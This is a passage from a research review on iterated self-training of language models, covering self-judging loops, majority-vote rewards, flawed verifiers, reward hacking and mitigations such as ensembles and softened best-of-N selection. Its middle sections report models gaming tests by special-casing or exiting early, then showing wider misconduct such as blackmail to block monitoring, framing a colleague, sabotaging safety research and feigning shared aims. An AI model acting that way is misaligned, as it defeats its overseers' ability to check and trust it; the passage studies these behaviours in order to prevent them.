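| 17.0% | 11.6% |

Most of the decline in answer quality came from changes in the judge. A control run had the same first update but used a frozen judge from then on. When initial agreement was 72.1%, quality fell by a further 12.8 points after that update if the model judged itself, but by only 0.1 points with the frozen judge. When initial agreement was 17.0%, it fell by a further 48.8 points if the model judged itself and 6.0 points with the frozen judge.

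A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, declined without any flipped verdicts. In three rounds, its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, and its agreement with GPT-5 fell from 71.8% to 44.4%.

Even a stable loop can fail if the choice of questions changes. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, prioritising questions on which the judge and GPT-5 disagreed most. Answer quality dropped to 74.5% after three rounds and 41.4% after six. They present this as an attack, but developers could accidentally cause a similar shift by collecting more of the questions that their model judges badly.

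### Rewarding the most common answer

Where answers are short and easy to compare, the model can score its own solutions by majority vote. It attempts each problem many times, and the solutions that reach the most common answer get a reward of 1. This can raise accuracy without anyone supplying the right answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on 70% of its problems, and right 20% of the time on the rest, where some wrong answer is more common. Its average accuracy is 48%. If it learns always to give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but it can no longer solve any of the other 30%.

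In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested majority voting with online reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem and trained on all of them. With each of three training sets, its peak accuracy on competition mathematics tests was roughly double its starting accuracy. With two of the sets, it matched the peak accuracy of a model trained on the correct answers. With the third and largest set, it reached about 75% of that model's final performance.

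Accuracy on the third set peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. As it collapsed, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the base model jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Training for more than two passes through one of the other sets caused a similar collapse.

An answer that ignores the problem earns the full reward if every sample agrees on it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes this happening in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science problems. The model correctly worked out that a mixture needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a rotating wheel after deriving the right formula. Both answers received full reward.

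This result may have started with hard problems, where the model's answers are so scattered that a few samples with the final answer 0 can win the majority vote. Training on those samples makes 0 more common on other problems, which helps it win there too. The same could happen in a best-of-N loop that kept the majority answers, though perhaps more slowly, because the votes stay fixed until the next round's batch is sampled.

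The damage doesn't always spread to other abilities. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that had collapsed under majority voting in mathematics did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge, while models rewarded for their own certainty got worse at those tasks too. The paper suggests that majority voting mainly corrupts the final answer and leaves most of the reasoning intact. This isn't always so, since Shafayat and colleagues saw nearly random text.

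### Guarantees of consistency

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most optimistic theory. Its self-reward is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to its own answer, as in sharpening. The paper measures the initial model's uncertainty by κ, the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If p is 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the others, κ is 6.

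Their main result covers T rounds with n samples each. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

[1 / (γδ√n)] × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Here c is the lowest probability of a top answer on any prompt in any round, including the start, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and its nearest rival. The second term in the large bracket shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor starting model.

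The formula is weaker support for this than it seems. Since every p is at least c, κ can't exceed 1/c. The term that shrinks is therefore never larger than the one that stays, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The bound is also very weak for long answers. If each of the 400 tokens in a top answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. With c that small, no realistic number of samples would make the bound useful. The proof also requires that the model can represent the ideal result of each update.

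More importantly, the guarantee is about consistency. A model that usually forgets to exclude the multiples of 4 in the counting problem, and so answers 20 instead of 15, would satisfy the guarantee by answering 20 almost every time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a closely related result for majority voting, in which the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1. That paper calls the outcome model collapse, whereas Fu and colleagues present their result as the reason self-rewarding works. Either description can be right, depending on whether the model's most likely answers were good to begin with.

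### When self-judging helps

| Model | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | its own written scores | improved in both self-judged rounds, with Claude 2 deciding when to stop |
| Llama-3.1-8B | its own verdicts, 84.8% initial agreement with GPT-5 | quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | its own verdicts, 71.8% initial agreement | quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | majority vote over 32 solutions | accuracy roughly doubled, then collapsed in longer runs |

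The successful runs started with a judge that was right about most of the model's own answers, and they ended before the model found an easier way to score well. Model size may matter mainly because larger models tend to be better judges. However, no fixed level of agreement is safe. Qwen-3-4B improved slightly on a reasoning benchmark with an initial agreement of 78.5%, while Llama-3.1-8B got worse on the safety task with about 76%. Longer runs are riskier because a collapse can't be detected from the model's own reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a small set of problems with known answers would show when to stop.

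Where no answer key exists, developers can ask people or a stronger model to judge a sample of the latest answers. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), for example, has people separately score essays that one language model edits using another's feedback. Zhu and colleagues tested how many labels such a check needs. In the full evaluation, agreement was 91.1% after normal training and 74.4% after training on the badly judged questions. Estimates from 32 labels averaged 90.5% and 73.3%, with standard deviations of 3.0 and 4.3 points. So 32 labels are enough to tell these two runs apart, but could easily miss a fall from 80% to 76%. With 256 labels, the standard deviations were 1.1 and 1.7 points.

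Agreement can also be high when the judge is useless. If 90% of the answers are safe, a judge that calls every answer safe agrees with the outside verdict 90% of the time, but its verdicts can't be used to choose between answers. Developers also need to know how many of the bad answers the judge catches. In this example, a sample of 32 answers would contain about three bad ones, which is too few to estimate that.

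## Wrong lessons from answers that pass the check

A stored solution or a set of tests stays fixed as the model changes, unlike a model that judges its own answers. But such a check looks at only part of each answer, while fine-tuning trains the model on all of it, with every token counting equally in the loss. If the check reads only the last two or three tokens of a 400-token solution to a maths problem, more than 99% of the text the model learns from is unchecked, including any faulty steps.

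### Right answers from faulty reasoning

A false positive is an answer that passes the check without meeting the true objective. In maths, this is usually a right final answer with an invalid step in the reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled solutions from three models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters and had another model, Qwen3-32B, examine the reasoning behind each right answer. Between 20% and 40% of the right answers had faulty reasoning. The share was highest on problems that a model rarely solved, so the few solutions that a loop collects for its hardest problems are the least trustworthy. Singh and colleagues found that hints like those in STaR make false positives more common.

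Ding and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with online reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with faulty reasoning stayed at around 30%. At that share, if accuracy rose from 30% to 60%, these answers would grow from 9% to 18% of everything the model wrote. Exact rounds would also keep the share constant, because a pass/fail filter can't separate two passing answers.

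This seems to conflict with the proof by Wen and colleagues that training favours sound reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 40% of its attempts and gets 90% of those right, while only 20% of its faulty attempts end in the right answer. Faulty reasoning then produces 25% of the right answers. After an exact round, it accounts for 25% of all attempts instead of 60%, an improvement the proof predicts. If this improvement carries over to new problems, and faulty attempts still fail as often as before, only 7% of the right answers in the next round will come from faulty reasoning. If the model has instead learned which shortcuts happen to work, the share can stay at 25%. The flat share in Ding and colleagues' run is closer to the second outcome.

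When the researchers scored these faulty solutions as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually did much better on a set of competition problems. They conclude that a weak model benefits from faulty solutions because it has few sound ones to learn from. Their method therefore gives a sound solution 1, a right answer with faulty reasoning 0 and a wrong answer −1, and compares each score with the average for the same problem. Training then encourages faulty solutions while most attempts fail, because 0 is above average, and discourages them once most attempts succeed and the average rises above 0. A best-of-N loop could imitate this by keeping faulty solutions in the first round and rejecting them later.

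These rates depend on the grader. Ding and colleagues found that many models are too strict and flag trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction. Wen and colleagues had their grader check each solution three times. If a grader wrongly accepts a faulty solution 20% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, 0.8% of faulty solutions pass all three checks. But if it also wrongly rejects a sound solution 10% of the time, 27% of sound solutions fail at least one check. In practice, a single grader is likely to repeat some of its mistakes, so repetition probably helps less than in this example.

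### Programs that pass weak tests

A program can pass three tests and still fail on other inputs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two public programming benchmarks in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. To measure how much harm such tests do in training, Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps of online reinforcement learning. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred automatically generated ones. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds.

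The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, the model trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower than the other model, and the true gap is unlikely to exceed 0.75 points.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. About 48% were certainly wrong, with an error range of 36% to 61%. Many of the others may have failed because of quirks in the stricter tests. In two other model families, 45% and 63% of such programs were wrong.

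False positives didn't become more common during training. Their rate reached its long-run level within the first few steps, then stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and none appeared to be a deliberate trick. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models already made and didn't teach them to exploit the tests. The experiments cover only small models and short runs, so larger models might still learn this.

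Sixteen samples per task from the untrained model were enough to predict where the false positives would occur. The share of these samples that passed only the weak tests had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives rewarded later.

A trick that works on every task is more dangerous than mistakes that differ from task to task, because a model can apply little of what it learns from those mistakes to new tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) cites evidence that language models used as judges, such as GPT-4o, accept 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that begin with "Let's solve this problem step by step".

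Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 5% of both right and wrong answers begin with this phrase. The judge accepts every right answer and half of the wrong answers that use the phrase, but rejects all other wrong answers. Answers with the phrase then pass 75% of the time and the rest 50%, so each round multiplies the odds of using the phrase by 1.5. If accuracy doesn't change, the phrase appears in 29% of answers after five rounds and 57% after eight.

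### From gaming the check to wider misconduct

Some programs pass without attempting the task, for example by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. Researchers call this reward hacking. Fine-tuning on such programs teaches the model the trick, but it can also change how the model behaves in unrelated situations, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples of gaming from an earlier project, *School of Reward Hacks*. The model then gave some harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Fine-tuning on similar examples without the gaming didn't have this effect. Training on insecure code also led to misconduct, as did training on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model treats such examples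 as signs of bad intent and shifts its general behaviour to match.

These models learned from examples that others had prepared. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) instead trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on its own answers. This followed a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models learned to game programming tasks and then sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Jose and Stastny used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by returning the expected outputs directly, and the system prompt hinted at both tricks. Training lasted 24 steps.

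The researchers then looked for misconduct in simulated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. They averaged these results with eight ratings of simulated conversations into one score, where higher is worse. Five runs in which the model had learned to game the tests scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misconduct rose as the model learned to game the tests, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to do so.

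Gaming didn't meaningfully change how often the model judged ethical questions by their consequences. But it did when Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 19,000 synthetic documents describing reward hackers as people who reason this way. Which other behaviours change therefore seems to depend on what the model already associates with gaming. Ordinary training text presumably links cheating to other bad conduct. The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment looked like honest attempts, so they may not trigger this association, though Zhang didn't test for wider misconduct.

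One objection is that the environment was artificial, since an honest solution couldn't pass and the prompt described the tricks. The runs that never learned to game used the same problems and hints, so neither can explain the misconduct on its own. This partly answers the objection, but it doesn't show how often a model would learn to game under ordinary conditions. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because some other open models that learned to game their tests showed little wider misconduct, or showed it inconsistently. Jose and Stastny used one model and one environment, with another language model doing the scoring, so their results show that gaming can lead to wider misconduct but are a poor guide to how often it will.

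### More gaming from clean samples

Removing every answer that games the check does not always solve the problem, as Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each had several tests, one of them wrong. A program could pass every test only by special-casing the wrong one. The system prompt told the model to do this if necessary, and 28% of its answers did.

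The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and used a language model as a judge to select honest ones. They checked the selection by hand and removed two or three gamed solutions that the judge had missed, which left 146 honest solutions. They then deleted the instruction to game the tests from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these solutions. On new problems of the same kind, the model gamed the tests significantly more often than before. When they left the instruction in the training prompts, the model gamed the tests less often.

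The likely cause is the reasoning that came before each program. The model mentioned the tests in half of the selected answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one answer, it considered working around the wrong tests before writing an honest program. The researchers deleted the instruction that had encouraged such reasoning before fine-tuning, so the model learned to reason this way without being asked. On new problems, the reasoning sometimes ended with the model gaming the tests.

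Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection to that trait. This works best when the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it share a base model, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other models on the honest solutions. GPT-4o also gamed more often afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had gamed often from the start, did so less. But every model gamed more than it did after training with the instruction left in, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning on the programs without the reasoning would be a more direct test, and the researchers agree it would be valuable.

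The manual check, and the fact that the effect also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge, count against some readers' suspicion that the training set still contained gamed solutions. Sampling ten answers also keeps most of the problems that most invited gaming, though some readers suspected that filtering had removed them. If the model games a problem 90% of the time, there is still a 65% chance that at least one of ten answers is honest.

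Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why the leading models of 2025 gamed their tasks. A standard best-of-N loop trains the model on the same prompts that produced the answers, which reduced gaming in the experiment. The risk arises when developers sample with special instructions and then delete them before training, as STaR does with its hints.

### Telling the model that gaming is allowed

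Inoculation prompting does the reverse. Developers ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then leave the request out when people use the model. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value. Some versions of the training prompts asked for code that would work only on that test. When given ordinary prompts, the models trained with this request wrote more correct programs and gamed the test less than a model trained without it.

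Two of the four requests produced models that did better than the initial model, although every training example was gamed. Wichers and colleagues think the model still learned to write valid code and follow instructions. Unrelated requests worked much less well, so the benefit didn't come simply from changing the prompt.

Tan and colleagues propose that requesting a behaviour makes it less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change. If a gamed solution is treated as a single choice with probability p, the loss is −ln p, and its gradient with respect to that choice's raw score (logit) is −(1 − p). Under an ordinary prompt with p = 0.01, the push towards gaming has size 0.99. If a request for gaming raises p to 0.9, the push falls to 0.1.

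Two of their tests support this. In one, a prompt that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention the bad behaviour failed to prevent emergent misalignment. In the other, they taught a model that "Alice" writes in capital letters. Prompts that relied on this association worked only after the model had learned it.

The same idea fits the experiment with clean samples.

| Experiment | Training answers | Training prompt | Gaming afterwards |
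|---|---|---|---|
| Azarbal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | honest | with the instruction to game | less than before |
| Azarbal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | honest | instruction deleted | more than before |
| Wichers and colleagues, Qwen-2-7B | gamed | no request | more than before |
| Wichers and colleagues, Qwen-2-7B | gamed | request to game added | less than without the request |

In each case, the model seems to learn whatever the prompt doesn't already explain. An honest program is unexpected after an instruction to game the tests, so training on it makes the model more honest. Reasoning about how to get past them is unexpected without such an instruction, so the model learns to do more of it.

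Inoculation also worked in Jose and Stastny's experiment, where they added a line to the system prompt stating that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to game the tests, but its misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. Similarly, when Tan and colleagues trained a model with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", it showed much less misconduct on unrelated questions but kept the narrow behaviour it had learned from the examples. They suggest that this is because the prompt described malice and not the narrow behaviour. Developers who want to prevent gaming itself probably need to request gaming in the prompt.

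In a loop, permission to game can also change the model's answers, and Jose and Stastny warn that it can speed up gaming. Wichers and colleagues suggest sampling with the ordinary prompt and adding the request to game only for training, but they left this to future work. It would be easy in a best-of-N loop, where sampling and fine-tuning are separate steps. Developers might not need to know which answers are gamed, because adding the requests to clean data caused no significant loss of performance on the main tasks, although it made one model worse at following instructions.

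The wording of the request matters a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues recommend choosing the request that, before training, most often produces the unwanted behaviour. In four tests, this frequency had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.90 with how well a request worked. It didn't help in choosing a request for the Qwen base model, which hadn't learned to follow instructions and didn't game under any of the requests.

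Results also vary between models. Jose and Stastny cite an earlier replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation. They also tried to give permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented gaming as useful because it helps developers find and fix loopholes. The model then defended this view, even when challenged. But after it learned to game the tests, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misconduct, worse than any of the five runs without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the association between gaming and misconduct. A model's stated opinion of gaming is therefore a poor predictor of what it will learn from gamed answers.

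Inoculation may also hide misconduct without removing it. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out wider misconduct that the prompt didn't call for in an inoculated model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports similar results for GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Misconduct under that prompt is weak evidence of hidden misconduct, because the prompt calls for it, but the model also misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. A model that passes a standard test after inoculation may therefore still misbehave when a user's prompt resembles those used in training.

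## Ways to limit over-optimisation

Developers often have no exact check to replace a flawed metric, but they can limit the damage it does. They can select less strongly, improve the metric, restrict how far training moves the model, or detect when quality stops rising. Most of these remedies sacrifice some improvement or require extra computation, and nearly all work better with some reliable judgements of quality.

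### Finding a safe N

The easiest remedy is to use a smaller N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which answers got worse above N = 16 when a quarter of the reward model's training labels were wrong. Human annotators disagree at about that rate. The safe value of N depends on the metric, so developers have to measure it for each one.

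Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this with a method called HedgeTune. It needs a set of answers scored by both the metric and a more reliable judge, such as a much larger reward model. HedgeTune converts each metric score to a percentile u between 0 and 1 and estimates the true quality q(u) of answers at that percentile. The average quality of the best of N is then

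∫₀¹ q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du,

and HedgeTune looks for the N at which this stops rising.

Suppose q(u) = u − 0.8u²⁰, where u is an answer's percentile on the metric and q(u) is its quality. Quality then rises with the percentile for most answers but drops to 0.2 at the very top. The expected quality of the answer selected from N samples is N/(N + 1) − 0.8N/(N + 20). This is 0.46 for a single sample, peaks at 0.67 when N = 5, and falls to 0.59 at N = 16 and 0.38 at N = 64.

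When training is iterated, this N is the limit for the whole run. Two exact rounds of best-of-5 are equivalent to one round of best-of-25, which lowers average quality to 0.52. If the developers repeated the calibration after the first round, they would find that they should stop.

Khalaf and colleagues state that average quality can have at most one turning point as N grows, which would make the best N easy to find. Their theorem covers any bounded measure of quality, but seems to need a further condition. Suppose the only good answers score between the 80th and 90th percentiles on the metric or above the 99.9th. The chance of selecting a good answer rises from 10% at N = 1 to 28% at N = 6, falls to 7% at N = 30, and reaches 63% at N = 1,000. Developers should therefore test a range of N values instead of stopping at the first peak.

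### Softening the choice

Soft best-of-N chooses among the N answers at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λr), where r is the metric score. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N, and λ = 0 makes every answer equally likely.

Suppose a model writes four replies to a question. A, B and C are honest and score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, while D cites an invented source and scores 0.9. Ordinary best-of-4 always selects D. With λ = 10, the soft version selects D 83% of the time and B, the best honest reply, 11% of the time. With λ = 2, it selects D 37% of the time and B 25%. Softening doesn't identify D as bad, so it reduces the harm only by weakening all selection.

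With large batches, t exact rounds at selection strength λ have the same effect as one round at strength tλ, so developers who plan four rounds should divide the λ they consider safe for one round by four.

Khalaf and colleagues tested softening on 60,000 replies to one prompt, using a metric they had made misleading for the top 5%. With a well-chosen λ, average quality was about 10% higher than with ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on a gold model's preferences. A tuned λ kept quality at its peak where over-optimisation occurred, but if a reward model was misleading from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which means not selecting at all. They needed gold scores to find these settings, so softening depends on having some reliable judgements.

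### Penalising unusual answers

A bad answer that fools the metric often differs from the model's other answers to the same prompt. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, therefore select the answer y with the highest value of

r(x, y) + β × (average similarity of y to all N answers),

where β sets how much typicality counts. To measure similarity, a separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a formula compares the lists.

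In the example, suppose A has a similarity of 0.8 to both B and C, B and C have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, and D has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the others. The average for each reply includes its similarity to itself, which is 1.

| Reply | Metric score | Average similarity | Total, β = 0.5 | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1.20 | 4.00 |
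| B | 0.7 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 1.35 | 3.95 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 1.25 | 3.85 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 2.90 |

With β = 0.5, the penalty is too weak and the rule still selects D. It selects B for any β between 0.8 and 4. Above 4, it selects A, the most typical reply, even though A has the lowest score. The rule would also reject D if D were an unusually good answer.

Jinnai and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with up to 128 samples per prompt. They used three reward models whose rankings agreed only weakly with the gold model's (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.40). The rule beat ordinary best-of-N in most settings. The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the reward model and the task, but about ten prompts with gold scores were enough to find a good value. The main drawback is that the rule compares every pair of answers, which takes 8,128 comparisons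 per prompt with 128 samples.

They also trained models with DPO, using the selected answer as the preferred one in each pair and the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. These models got higher gold-model scores than models trained on pairs from ordinary best-of-N. This is the most direct evidence that a gentler selection rule also produces better training data, though the experiment covered only one round and no people rated the results.

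Later rounds could weaken the penalty, because it measures how typical an answer is of the latest model. Suppose that after one round, a second reply with an invented source replaces C, and its similarity is 0.8 to D and 0.2 to A and B. Each of the four replies then has an average similarity of 0.55, so D wins for any value of β. Comparing new answers with samples from the base model would avoid this, but would require generating those samples.

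### Pessimism about rare answers

A reward model may be accurate on typical answers and badly wrong on rare ones. Let ε be its root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. For any policy π, the average size of the error on that policy's answers is at most

ε × √ρ, where ρ is the average of π(y | x)/p₀(y | x) over answers from π

and p₀ is the base model. For exact best-of-N without ties, ρ = N²/(2N − 1). The limit on the error is 2.9ε after one round of best-of-16, 11.3ε after two and 181ε after four.

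Huang and colleagues use this fact in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* to design a selection rule that penalises ρ directly. The rule multiplies the probability of each answer by

max(0, (r − c)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty and the cut-off c makes the new probabilities add up to one. An answer's weight grows only in proportion to its score above the cut-off, so no answer can gain very much. If the four replies are equally likely and β = 0.1, then c = 0.6, and the rule selects D 75% of the time and B 25%. With β = 0.4, it selects D 39% of the time.

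Limiting reliance on a metric where it could be most wrong is called pessimism. Drawing more samples makes the selected answers follow the intended distribution more closely but doesn't increase the selection pressure. With a fixed β, quality therefore can't fall below a guaranteed level as N grows.

Huang and colleagues compared the rule with best-of-8,192 on GSM8K, using answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from the base model.

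| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic rule with the best β |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +12.4 ± 0.9 |

Pessimism prevented harm from the weakest reward model but gave no benefit with the two strongest. The comparison favours pessimism, because the researchers tuned β but not N. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly did at least as well, in either accuracy or the number of samples needed. They also prove that the pessimistic rule can have a far lower win rate than their rule of picking at random from the top N/M answers. Pessimism is therefore most useful when developers can't tell in advance which N is safe.

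*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead makes the reward estimates more pessimistic, using a single existing reward model without retraining it. The paper presents this as an alternative to using several reward models, which it describes as too expensive for most organisations.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one may not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine a group, or ensemble, of models. One takes the mean of their scores, another takes the lowest score, and the last takes

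mean − λ × variance,

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Suppose three reward models score replies B and D as follows, and λ = 0.5.

| Reply | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| D | 1.9, 0.8, 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.0 | 0.60 |

The mean still favours D because one model overrates it so much. The other two methods favour B.

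Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then used best-of-N with up to 12,500 samples.

With correct labels, all three methods ended with gold scores about 30% higher than a single reward model did on average. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75%. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance prevented any visible over-optimisation, but taking the mean did not when labels were noisy. The gains persisted with larger reward models and more data.

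Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, which used human preferences instead of a gold model. They pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models per task and model size. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining chose different best-of-16 answers more than half the time.

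Ensembles of reward models performed better when their members had different pretraining. In a summarisation test, a larger reward model judged the selected summaries against ordinary samples from the policy. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons on average. Those selected by an ensemble won 87.3% when its members shared the same pretraining and 90% when their pretraining differed.

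All members of an ensemble shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot against an ensemble with reinforcement learning, the share of its replies containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Penalising disagreement can't prevent such errors, because the reward models agree. If all three models in the example gave D a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.7, every method would select D.

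The most effective ensembles also take the most compute, since each member needs its own pretraining. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews less compute-intensive designs that share most of one network or average the weights of several models. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that these designs limit over-optimisation less well, because reward models that shared pretraining tended to overrate the same answers.

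### Testing a new reward model under selection

Developers can also try to build a single reward model that is harder to exploit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested several designs on prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data. They used each model for PPO and for best-of-N with up to 405 samples.

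Two earlier designs each failed one of the tests. GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, improved the gold score with PPO, but the score fell with best-of-N. ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, had the opposite result. A reward model that works with one optimisation method may therefore fail with another, so developers should test it with the selection rule and the N they plan to use.

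Zhang and colleagues propose training one network on two tasks: predicting which of two answers people prefer, and rating answers for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Their model did better than the alternatives in both tests, even when they used only its preference score for selection. Training on the ratings seems to have improved what the shared network learned. When the researchers trained separate models for the two tasks and combined their scores, best-of-N selection gave worse results than with an ordinary reward model. A 7-billion-parameter reward model judged the results throughout, so the tests would not reveal errors that it shared with the smaller models.

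### Why KL penalties give mixed results

Coste and colleagues found that PPO with a single reward model and noisy labels needed a KL penalty of strength 0.2 to stop over-optimisation, and this penalty greatly reduced the final quality. When they used the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, or penalised the variance of the ensemble's scores, a strength of 0.01 was enough and quality barely fell.

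The experiments with RAFT and ReST gave no clear evidence that a KL penalty helps in iterated best-of-N. Jinnai and colleagues tried a KL penalty in their selection rule and found that it rarely improved on ordinary best-of-N.

One reason for these mixed results is that KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, regardless of whether the change is good or bad. A KL penalty works well if the metric's errors grow steadily with distance from the base model, because it then keeps the policy from moving far enough for the errors to dominate. If the metric is accurate, the penalty only prevents improvement.

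KL divergence also gives little weight to rare answers. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, the policy that gave one-in-a-million answers 1% of the time had a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, but its ρ, which limits the average error, was about 101. A penalty on ρ would have discouraged this policy far more strongly than a KL penalty.

KL is also a noisy measurement when the penalty applies to individual answers. For one question about Broadway actors, Jinnai and colleagues obtained KL values from 627 to 5,870 across 128 answers. The calculation treats "I will" and "I'll" as entirely different text, so a harmless change of wording can affect the penalty more than a false claim.

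Developers also have to choose which model to measure the distance from. A penalty on distance from the previous round's model limits the change in each round, but these changes can add up over many rounds. To limit the total change, developers can penalise distance from the base model instead. Aouad and colleagues showed that the amount of preference data gives a rough estimate of the upper limit for this total.

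### Human data, restarts and early stopping

Mixing human answers into each training set also keeps the model closer to its starting point. In the earlier example of a reward model that prefers invented sources, three rounds of best-of-16 raised the share of replies with invented sources from 1% to almost 100%. If sound human answers make up 20% of every training set, the share is 12% after the first round, 69% after the second and 80% after the third.

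The fault still spreads because each round of selection makes a rare fault nearly 16 times as common, and mixing in human data reduces that by only a fifth. The fault would become rarer only if human answers made up more than 15/16 of the training set, which would leave little room for self-improvement. Mixing in human data limits how bad the model can get, but doesn't make strong selection on a faulty metric safe.

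Restarting each round from the base model's weights, as ReST-EM does, can reduce overfitting. Inoculation prompting may limit what else the model learns from answers that game the metric. Neither method corrects the metric, but fresh labels on the latest model's answers can correct it, as they did for Wolf and colleagues.

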